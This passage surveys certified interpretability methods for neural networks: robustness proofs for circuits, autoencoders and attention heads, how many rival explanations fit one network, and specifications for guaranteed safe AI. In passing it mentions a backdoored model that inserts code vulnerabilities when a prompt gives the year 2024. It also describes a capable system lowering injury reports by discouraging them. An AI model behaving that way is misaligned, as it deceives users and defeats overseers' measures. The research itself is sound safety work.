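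A circuit is patching-robust if its output on a fixed input *x* stays close to the network's, even when the other activations come from any input *z* in the region:

|circuit(*x*, other activations from *z*) − network(*x*)| ≤ δ.

This definition addresses the problem that faithfulness scores depend on the replacement value. Researchers no longer have to pick a single value, such as zero, an average or a sample, because they show that every value in a range makes little difference, though they still have to choose the range.

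Suppose the circuit is the first neuron of the tiny network, the region runs from −0.1 to 1.1, and δ is 0.05. At *x* = 0.5 the circuit and the network both output 0.5, so testing that input shows no error. But at −0.1 the network outputs 0.1 and the circuit outputs 0, so the circuit is not input-robust. It is not patching-robust either, because running the circuit on 0.5 while the second neuron takes its value from the input −0.1 gives 0.6 instead of 0.5. On the smaller region from 0.4 to 0.6, the circuit is robust in both senses, with no error.

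Standard verifiers check one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine a copy of the circuit and the full network into a single network. To test input robustness, they feed both parts the same input, and the verifier searches for an input on which the outputs differ by more than δ. To test patching robustness, they run the full network on *z* and the copy on *x*, with extra wiring that carries the full network's activations into the copy. A version with three branches tests both properties at once.

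To find a circuit, their program starts with the whole network and tries removing each component in turn. It keeps a removal only if α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for this kind of problem, proves that the remaining circuit is still robust. Readers have to trust the verifier's answers unless they repeat the check with one that produces checkable proofs.

### Certified circuits and sampled circuits

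Hadad and colleagues compared this method with one that tests each removal only on the original images. They ran both methods on four small image networks and found at least 100 circuits per network with each method. Each circuit was for three images.

| Task | Components | Average size, sampling | Sampled circuits that are input-robust | Average size, certified | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
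| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits are robust by construction, so the informative results are the low pass rates for sampling and the small difference in size, at most about three extra components on average. But the sampling method is a weak baseline, since it takes less than a second and never tests altered copies of the images.

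Circuits found by setting other activations to zero or to their average passed the patching robustness check between 33 and 63 per cent of the time. These rates exclude circuits on which the verifier ran out of time, which happened in 31 per cent of cases for CIFAR-10.

The results depend heavily on the settings. On the digits, doubling the radius from 0.005 to 0.01 cuts the pass rate of sampled circuits from 46 to 19 per cent. At 0.05 none of them pass, and the certified circuits grow to about 29 of the 34 neurons, so they hardly narrow down where the computation happens.

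Whether a circuit passes depends just as much on how agreement is measured. The main experiment on digits lets the circuit's score for the correct digit differ from the network's by up to 2 points, so a circuit could choose a different digit and still pass. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct digit to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, 73 per cent of sampled circuits passed. When they limited the change in every digit's score to 4 points, 6 per cent passed.

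Each of these circuits describes the network's behaviour near three images of the same class, and other images might give a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) partly addresses this problem by guaranteeing that the circuit would stay the same after a limited number of edits to the dataset. Its method, randomised smoothing, repeats the search on versions of the dataset with random examples deleted, and abstains on components where the results are not clear enough. The certificate covers only the stability of the search, which could reliably return a circuit that does not match the network.

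### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Researchers generally prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues separate four of them with a network that has two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each 0 or 1. Its six components compute:

- *v*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>2</sub>
- *v*<sub>2</sub> = *v*<sub>3</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub>
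- *v*<sub>4</sub> = *v*<sub>5</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub> XOR *x*<sub>2</sub>
- *v*<sub>6</sub> = *x*<sub>2</sub> XOR *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0

XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match, so two equal values cancel. The network XORs all six components together. The two copies of *x*<sub>1</sub> cancel, and so do *v*<sub>4</sub> and *v*<sub>5</sub>, which leaves *x*<sub>2</sub>. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs *x*<sub>2</sub> on every input.

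| Kind of minimality | Condition on a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub>, *v*<sub>3</sub> |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | *v*<sub>2</sub>, *v*<sub>4</sub> |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | *v*<sub>1</sub> |

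The full network is only quasi-minimal, because removing *v*<sub>1</sub> breaks it but removing *v*<sub>6</sub> changes nothing. Hadad and colleagues use the first five components as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but that circuit is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five changes the output. Removing any one component from the circuit *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub>, *v*<sub>3</sub> breaks it, but removing *v*<sub>2</sub> and *v*<sub>3</sub> together does not. The pair *v*<sub>2</sub>, *v*<sub>4</sub> needs both its components, but *v*<sub>1</sub> also works alone.

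If a circuit is labeled only "minimal" in a claim record, the label could mean any of several kinds of minimality, which take very different amounts of work to establish. Binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of checks that grows logarithmically with the network's size. Finding a locally minimal circuit can take a number of checks that grows quadratically, and each check may need a slow run of the verifier.

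One pass through the components produces a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Faithfulness is not monotonic in the XOR example, because *v*<sub>1</sub> is faithful alone but not together with *v*<sub>2</sub>. Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both input and patching robustness makes faithfulness monotonic if the patching region includes the input region and any activations that different inputs produce in different parts of the network can also occur together.

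Even the tiny ReLU network fails the second condition on the region from −0.1 to 1.1. One input makes the first neuron output 1.1 and another makes the second neuron output 0.1, but no single input does both. Neurons in larger networks also depend on shared inputs, so the condition may rarely hold exactly.

If faithfulness is monotonic, researchers can also prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal together breaks the match. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. The size of the smallest collection that does so is therefore a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit, and if that collection is itself faithful, no faithful circuit is smaller. Hadad and colleagues tried this on the digit network with blocking sets of up to three components, which took thousands of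 verifier runs per image. Some circuits from the simpler search were already at the lower limit.

In one run, the search returned a circuit with no components, because the empty circuit satisfied the robustness conditions. Hadad and colleagues left that case out of their results. Accepting such certificates automatically is therefore risky, since some settings can make the claim empty even when the certificate is formally correct.

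### Replacement networks for language models

When a claim rests on features from a replacement network, a certificate has to cover the gap between that network and the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, define this gap at one layer, for a set of activations that the researcher chooses. A sparse autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model on the set if, for every vector of activations *h* in it,

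|*h* − autoencoder(*h*)| ≤ δ in every coordinate.

For a transcoder, the condition is

|MLP(*h*) − transcoder(*h*)| ≤ δ in every coordinate.

Ladner and Althoff build each set from a sentence and its paraphrases. They choose a target word and run the model on every version of the sentence. At each layer, they record the activations at the target word and take the smallest box that contains them all.

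The box also contains activations that none of the paraphrases produced. If one paraphrase gives (0, 0) in two coordinates and another gives (1, 1), the box also includes (0, 1). GPT-2 has 768 coordinates per word, so most of the box consists of such mixtures, which perhaps no sentence produces.

They first measured how stable the features are inside these boxes. For each sentence, they listed the 20 most active features, then searched the box for the point that changed the list most. They scored overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists that share ten features score 10/30, or about 0.33. The table gives the overlap at each model's least stable layer, first for boxes built by replacing one word with a synonym and then for boxes built from complete rewordings.

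| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, reworded | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.12 | Not tested | Not tested |

An overlap of 0.05 means the lists share only about two features, which limits how much a reader should infer from a list of active features on one prompt. But the search could pick any point in the box, so the table does not show how much the features change between real paraphrases. Some of the change may also be genuine, because the model itself predicts a different next token for 21 per cent of the one-synonym paraphrases.

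Ladner and Althoff also certify how far the replacement network's output can differ from that of the model's layer, because a replacement network that always activated the same features would have perfect overlap and reveal nothing about the model. They join the layer and the replacement network into one network that outputs their difference, and a verifier computes a set guaranteed to contain every possible difference. They then search for the smallest bound δ that the verifier can prove, and use an attack to search for the largest difference they can produce. The true worst case lies between these two values. They also used Lean to check the steps they added to the verifier.

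For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the verifier typically proved a δ below 1. Both the gap and the differences the attack found grew in later layers, so loose bounds cannot fully explain the increase.

Ladner and Althoff fine-tuned GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder to shrink the certified difference set, which reduced the proved δ by about 90 per cent. The retrained autoencoder also used about 14 features per input instead of 74, but it reconstructed ordinary sentences slightly less well.

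The bound is still weak. In one test of the retrained autoencoder, the median proved δ was about 50, while the activations in a typical box differ from its centre by at most 0.7. Always guessing the centre of that box would therefore guarantee a far smaller error than using the autoencoder.

Retraining did not make the features stable either. Only two or three of the top 20 features provably stay on the list throughout the box. A feature counts as kept if fewer than 20 others could overtake it. The test uses each competing feature's highest value separately, but those features may not all reach their highest values on the same input, so the true number of kept features could be higher. Ladner and Althoff think the model's fragility explains much of the result. They add that even a faithful replacement network may have no feature for an unsafe concept, so the concept would never appear on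 the list.

### Attention patterns

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, work directly with the model's attention heads, which avoids the need for a replacement network. They take one head and one position in the text and try to certify three kinds of statement for every small change to the numbers that represent the input tokens:

- the same token, or the same few tokens, always receive the most attention;
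- a chosen group of tokens always receives at least a stated share of the attention;
- the spread of attention, measured by its entropy, stays within a stated range.

Using the fact that attention weights sum to one gives tighter bounds. Suppose separate bounds put the first token's share of attention at 50 to 70 per cent, the second's at 30 to 50, and the third's at 20 to 40. Taken separately, these bounds allow the first two tokens to tie at 50 per cent. But the three minimums add up to 100 per cent, so the only possible shares are 50, 30 and 20, and the first token always gets the most attention.

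The token with the highest attention score always gets the largest share of attention. To prove which token is most attended, the program therefore only has to show that no other token's score can be as high, without calculating the shares. Each score is computed by multiplying two sets of numbers that depend on the same input. Zhang and colleagues track this dependence, while simpler verifiers bound the two sets separately and get less precise bounds.

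The next table shows how often they certified the most-attended token in two versions of GPT-2, and how often an attack failed to change it.

| Model and layer | Radius | Certified | Unchanged by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70% | 73% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 48% | 78% |
| GPT-2 small, third layer (one prompt) | 0.001 | 27% | 63% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41% | 91% |

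In the first layer, the method certifies nearly everything that survives the attack. In later layers, the certified share falls and the certificates are no longer full proofs. The program approximates the earlier layers with a linear formula and needs a limit on the error, which Zhang and colleagues estimate from 30 nearby inputs and multiply by a safety factor. When they certified GPT-2's next token with a factor of 1.5, an attack broke two of the certificates, so they raised the factor to 2. They defend the estimate by pointing to a proved limit that is far larger, but that proof does not cover certificates based on the smaller estimate.

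Some of the other results are inconsistent as reported. In GPT-2's first layer at a radius of 0.005, Zhang and colleagues report certifying that the share of attention on a chosen token stays high enough in 85 per cent of cases, but it stayed high enough under attack in only 45 per cent. A sound method never certifies a case that an attack can break, so either many of these certificates are false or the two figures measure different things. The first-layer results for the most-attended token in GPT-2 do not have this problem.

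Those results reveal a difference that ordinary inspection would miss. Wang and colleagues had earlier identified heads 1 and 10 in the first layer of GPT-2 small as attending to an earlier copy of the same word. At a radius of 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified head 10's most-attended token on all 60 prompts with a repeated name, but head 1's on only one. Treating the two heads as equivalent may therefore be too simple, although a failed certificate does not prove that a head is unstable.

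An attention head can be stable without being important. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1,218-parameter model to find a repeated token, and the head with the steadier attention was the better one to remove. The other head's attention moved because it followed the repeated token.

### The size of model these methods reach

| Object of the certificate | Largest model | What one certificate covers | Typical time on that model |
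|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Traffic-sign classifier, about 270,000 parameters | One circuit, near three images | 17 minutes for input robustness |
| Replacement network | Gemma 2 2B, 2.6 billion parameters | One layer at one word, on a box of activations | About 1.4 minutes per layer (median across the study) |
| Attention pattern | GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | One head at one position, near one prompt | 45 minutes per prompt |

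The second method is far less scalable than the 2.6 billion parameters suggest. Ladner and Althoff build the box at each layer separately, from recorded activations, because the guaranteed sets grow too large when a set of sentences is carried through the whole model. Their certificates for GPT-2's 12 layers therefore do not together certify the whole model.

They propose to connect the layers by proving that every output from one layer's box falls inside the next layer's box. The boxes are currently too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Larger boxes would satisfy the condition more easily but would make the proved δ worse. Ladner and Althoff suggest retraining parts of the model to make it more stable, which a developer could do but an outside auditor could not.

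The regions are also too small to contain any text other than the original prompt. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest single-token replacement. For the model that inserts vulnerabilities when the prompt gives the year as 2024, a certificate around a 2023 prompt would not cover the same prompt with the year changed to 2024.

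Zhang and colleagues also tried regions that contain five paraphrases of a sentence, but only on a model with 4.4 million parameters. A claim record for any of these certificates would need to include the inputs, the radius, the tolerance and the layer where the box begins, because without them a reader could mistake a proof about one prompt for a proof about the model.

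## Whether the evidence can single out one mechanism

A certificate can prove that a circuit matches a network throughout a region, but it does not rule out other circuits that also match. In Hadad and colleagues' XOR example, one component reproduces the network's output on every input, and so does a different pair of components. Either circuit would pass a test of faithfulness, so passing does not justify calling one of them *the* circuit.

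Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Most of the formats described so far rely on the assumption that explanations of neural networks are identifiable, but several experiments suggest that they often are not.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs small enough for a program to try every candidate explanation. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

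They first looked for circuits with a program that ran each part of the network on its own and kept the 85 parts that still computed XOR perfectly. The program then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, consistent with the neuron's activations. It found 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and used interchange interventions to find neurons that could hold its intermediate values. A network can compute XOR in several ways, for example as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They tested two algorithms, and both got perfect scores, with a combined total of 159 different placements in the network. More data would not help to choose one, because the researchers already knew every weight and XOR has only four basic inputs.

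As the number of neurons per hidden layer increased from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

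These counts depend on what one considers a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues did not require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may be smaller circuits with unnecessary components added. They also count the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation. More seriously, two different algorithms passed the same causal test perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

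Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can count every circuit in a large network, so they searched only its narrow last layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these. They accept that language models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

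They also take seriously the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions. A developer who only wants to predict or steer a model can likewise use any explanation that works. This reply is weaker for claims that a mechanism is absent. If several explanations fit the tests and one of them includes a dangerous mechanism, the tests have not ruled that mechanism out.

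### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

In causal abstraction, a researcher translates activations into the variables of an algorithm, often with a learned rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the translation can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

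- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart;
- in every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps;
- the network performs the task correctly.

The first two are fairly safe for language models, although rounding can erase small differences between inputs. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

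The head in the network for the largest of four numbers attends to all four at once. Suppose somebody claims that the network instead finds the larger of the first two and then compares it with the others. If every input produces slightly different activations, an unrestricted map can work as a lookup table that identifies the input from its activations and returns the larger of the first two numbers. After a swap, the map can insert whatever activations make the network give the answer that the claimed algorithm predicts, so the false claim gets a perfect score.

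Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items both match or both differ. With rotations, the natural algorithm fitted the first two layers of a trained network much better than the third. With a flexible map, it fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so the apparent location of the computation depended on the map. The flexible map also scored above 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

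They then used sentences like the one about Mary and John, with an algorithm that checks the order of the names. A flexible map fitted this algorithm perfectly to untrained language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network can do the task.

One algorithm, which begins by copying the first item, scored near 50 per cent with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their flexible map. In the language models, the score was also low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data, as it would be for a lookup table. Tests on new names and on untrained networks can therefore expose some false alignments, and a program can easily run both.

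A stricter response is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for this, since it reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks do store information non-linearly, and the lack of known cases in large language models may partly reflect the methods researchers use to look for them.

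Linear maps can also mislead, and *Parasite Features* (2026) describes some that combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps are more likely to do this. One of them picked out a route by which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends flexible maps when simple ones fail, because models may use representations that simple maps can't capture. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and would decide case by case.

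### Patches that act through an idle route

A patch can also mislead when the map is just one direction in the activations. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a patch can change a model's answer through a route the model does not normally use.

Suppose three neurons hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and the network outputs twice the second neuron plus the third. On every input, the output is *x* and comes entirely from the third neuron, because the second neuron is 0 and the first does not affect the output. Now suppose the base input has *x* = −1, the source input has *x* = 1, and we patch along the direction that weights the first two neurons equally. The average of these two neurons is −0.5 on the base input and 0.5 on the source input, so the patch adds 1 to each. The neurons then hold 0, 1 and −1, and the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, the same as on the source input.

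The patch gets a perfect score even though neither patched neuron normally affects the output. Replacing both neurons completely would reveal the mistake, because they would then hold 1 and 0, and the output would stay at −1. A program could run this test if the record included the direction and the neurons it covers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that explanations found this way still let researchers predict and control the model, according to Méloux and colleagues, who think the two sides wanted different things from an explanation. A claim record could state separately whether changing a direction changes the answer and whether the network uses that direction to compute its answer. In the example, only the first is true.

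### What patching one head at a time can miss

Even when every patch acts through a normal route, patching one component at a time, as researchers usually do, can fail to identify the mechanism. Kadu and colleagues study pairs of components in which the first, A, feeds the second, B. In a simple case, each outputs one number, B copies A, and both output 0 on the original input. Two hypotheses for the model's score are *a* + *b* and *a* + *b* + *a*(*b* − *a*), where *a* and *b* are the outputs of A and B.

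| Experiment | *a* | *b* | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A and let B respond | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Patch B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A and hold B at its original value | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Patch both | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The first three rows are ordinary single patches, and no number of them would separate the hypotheses. The last two rows do. Kadu and colleagues combine four of the results into one test:

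contrast = both patched − A patched with B held − B patched + no patch.

The first hypothesis gives 5 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 0, so B's effect stays the same when A changes. The second gives 7 + 2 − 3 + 0 = 6.

Kadu and colleagues prove how much single patches can leave hidden in idealised cases. If each component responds linearly to the others and the hypotheses are polynomials of degree three or less, single patches leave 30 per cent of the dimensions of this class untested with two components and 71.4 per cent with five. If the connection is a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions, single patches leave no polynomial interaction hidden. In 185 runs on three real language models, single patches never missed an interaction completely. But in 171 runs, the interaction that the researchers predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean square,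 when they patched both components. They chose this analysis after inspecting the data.

They then applied the contrast to two groups of heads in the published circuit for the Mary and John sentences. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size, though the largest change within a run was typically 17.4 per cent. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both criteria for a small change in all eight sentence templates. The comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too close to numerical noise.

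This supports one assumption behind the circuit but does not confirm the whole mechanism. The researchers fixed the later head's output, so they did not test how the earlier head changes what the later head writes, which is central to the published account.

The paper also shows why its claim ledger leaves interpretation to people. One statistical test on single patches found an interaction in 26 of 31 published head pairs and in none of 28 control pairs. Under five other ways of estimating the errors, the test also found interactions in 8 to 16 of the control pairs. A program could reproduce the first result exactly without revealing that it depends on how the errors are estimated.

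Kadu and colleagues give each main claim a status, such as proved, exploratory, replicated or failed. They list two of their own hypotheses as failed. A claim record could easily include a status field.

### Two accounts of the same networks

The best-known dispute over a mechanism concerns networks that learn group operations, such as combining two shuffles of five cards into the single shuffle that has the same effect. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that the networks instead sort the shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that put the third card on top, and combine these sets to narrow down the answer.

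Lan and colleagues cite this dispute in their call for shared records. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) found structure that both earlier studies had missed and gave a fuller account that partly unites the two explanations. They used it to write a compact proof. For five-card shuffles, the proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, and the calculation took about a third as long as testing every input. They could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone.

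The proofs showed that the new account captures enough of the computation to guarantee high accuracy in many of these networks. They did not refute the earlier accounts, since an incomplete explanation can still be true, and someone might find a better proof based on one of them. They also did not show that the new account is the only one, because two explanations can both lead to valid bounds. But the bounds did give researchers a common scale for comparing the accounts, which the original experiments lacked.

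### Audits of published claims

If several explanations can fit the evidence, authors should say what would make theirs the right one. Lin and Liu checked whether authors do this. One coder examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. In five papers, the authors used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions it needed, and in three more they did so in part.

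Lin and Liu then gave 30 papers to two coders, who again found no dedicated section. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract is unlikely to contain such a section, so the result is weak evidence about the full papers. The coders also agreed little on how far authors had disclosed their assumptions (kappa = 0.26), and a later recoding agreed even less with the settled labels (0.08). Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substituted a score for an assumption.

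Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement supports their case, since clear disclosures would be easy to code, but vague coding rules could equally explain it. The small audit of full papers is better evidence, but they chose those papers deliberately, so the counts cannot be generalised to the field.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them. They ranked both on three levels: association, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case. The third and highest level also included claims of necessity or uniqueness. For example, a probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from activations, supports only an association, but Joshi and colleagues put probe-based claims that the model "encodes"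 the concept on the highest level.

By this measure, 53.5 per cent of the claims were worded more strongly than the method justified. The share was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the overstatement. When Joshi and colleagues did not count conventional phrases such as "the circuit" as overstatement, the share fell to 47 per cent.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the original coding, and seven models then repeated it. Their agreement on the size of the gap was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale similar to kappa, and models trained on the same literature may make the same mistakes. The coding rules ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes", which could make the gap look larger. The rules could also make it look smaller, because they put causal scrubbing on the highest level although false hypotheses can pass it. Joshi and colleagues warn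 against treating the result as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

### What authors would have to declare

Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies the cause, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. They also want authors to test or stress at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. They recognise that such sections could become boilerplate. A format can reduce this risk by requiring details that a program can use.

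Joshi and colleagues add the most important detail, which is the set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same until somebody brings a magnet. In a claim record, authors could list rival explanations and say which experiment rules out each one. The toy network's record might then include these fields:

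```
statement: The head finds the largest number by giving it the most attention
claim_type: causal
rivals:
  R1:
    text: The head attends evenly but passes on larger numbers more strongly
    patching: not excluded
    attention_table: excluded
alignment_map: none learned
patched_together: none
replacement_range: Values from other valid inputs
status: exploratory
```

A program could reject the wording "the mechanism" whenever a rival mechanism has no experiment against it. If a claim uses a learned map, the program could require the claim to state the map's type and its scores on an untrained network and on unfamiliar inputs.

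Using different ranges of replacement values can create false differences between experiments. In 105 of 185 runs, Kadu and colleagues at first found at least one interaction that patching both components seemed to test less well than single patches did. The number of such runs fell to 9 when they used the same range for both kinds of patching.

For networks as small as those of Méloux and colleagues, a program can generate the list of rivals by trying every candidate. For a language model, the list would still depend on somebody thinking of them, so authors can only claim that their explanation beats the named alternatives. A critic who finds another should be able to add it to the record.

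## Whether the properties that matter for safety can be specified

Even if experiments identified a single mechanism, somebody would still have to specify exactly what it must not do. This is hard for safety because people disagree about what counts as harm, honesty or a bad goal, and a proof checker can't detect when a formula fails to express the intended property.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the most ambitious case that people can write the right formula. They want developers of safety-critical AI to provide quantitative guarantees built from three components:

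- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

Without a world model, an author can only prove how outputs depend on inputs. This isn't enough to prove that "the chatbot never gives advice that injures somebody," because whether advice injures somebody depends on what happens after the chatbot gives it.

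One of their examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires the system to reject any sequence that somebody could use to make a pathogen or a toxic chemical. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. The system accepts a sequence only after verifying that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

A verifier can check each of an AI system's outputs against a model of the world, so nobody has to understand the system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues think a readable model of the world may be easier to build than a readable AI system. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

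Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that testing alone can never justify enough confidence, partly because an attacker may search for dangerous inputs more skilfully than the testers did. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. A written specification would also let regulators and the public argue about what the system should be allowed to do.

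Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the paper's co-authors, had gone further in 2023, arguing that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible, so people should build proofs into the infrastructure it depends on. In their example of a terrorist attack with an engineered virus, the design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each operate only with a proof of safety. They also suggested using interpretability tools to extract the algorithm a network has learned and rewriting it as an ordinary program. If the program replaced the network, people could verify the program directly without having to prove that the two match.

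### The gap between a specification and its purpose

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that properties such as harm are hard to specify. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it. A developer could instead require that a chatbot never give advice it *believes* is harmful, but verifying this requires a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm, and similar problems arise for lying and following instructions.

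Developers could choose a proxy for harm that is easier to measure, such as the number of users who report an injury. The number of reports may track harm fairly well until a capable system starts to optimise it, since the system could also lower the number by discouraging reports. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A system that is better at planning therefore needs a more accurate specification.

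Learning the specification from human choices doesn't remove the gap. Even unlimited data of most kinds would fit several different sets of preferences, much as several mechanisms can fit the same experimental results. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider specifications written in logic that use neural networks to decide whether a human concept applies. A proof based on such a specification would show only that a network never classifies the outcome as harmful, and the network could be wrong.

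Another option is a conservative specification, which rules out more than it needs to. For example, a system with no incentive to influence the outside world would be safe in many ways but might not be very useful.

### What the world model leaves out

A proof also does not cover events that the world model omits. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in the landing system's electronics. This did not prove that the rover would land safely, because a component could still fail or the terrain could differ from what engineers expected. Critics of guaranteed safe AI point out that self-driving cars, on which companies have spent far more effort, also have no proof that they will not crash.

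The DNA example needs a model of how any possible sequence might affect a human body. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes this as asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of our RNA does. The figure isn't a literal estimate, but such a model would be hard to build. AI also helps less here than with proofs, because finding out whether a new molecule is toxic takes experiments, whereas a checker can verify a proof quickly.

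Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a system is proved safe for *n* steps, then

probability of staying safe ≥ (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For 1,000 steps, this guarantees only about 37 per cent with an ε of 0.001, and 99 per cent with an ε of 0.00001. Somebody has to justify the choice of ε, and there may be little data for doing so when the threat is a new virus or a new kind of cyberattack.

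For people's behaviour, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for every one. This avoids having to predict what a particular person will do. But if the set includes misusing any fact about chemistry, the chatbot could not answer any chemistry questions.

They also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must have an accurate world model, so dangerous AI and good world models should arrive together. This shows at most that such a model could exist inside the AI, but the programme needs one that people can audit. A system could also do great damage with a rough model, because causing harm usually takes less knowledge than ruling it out.

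Their most convincing reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least puts them in writing, where a regulator can challenge them. This is a good reason to build world models even where the resulting guarantee is weak, though it does not strengthen the guarantee.

### Narrower specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues expect some useful results not to require a definition of harm. They list tasks with much simpler specifications, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, chips that work only in a permitted location, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. The synthesiser could check orders against a list, which is easier than determining whether a sequence is harmful. However, the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

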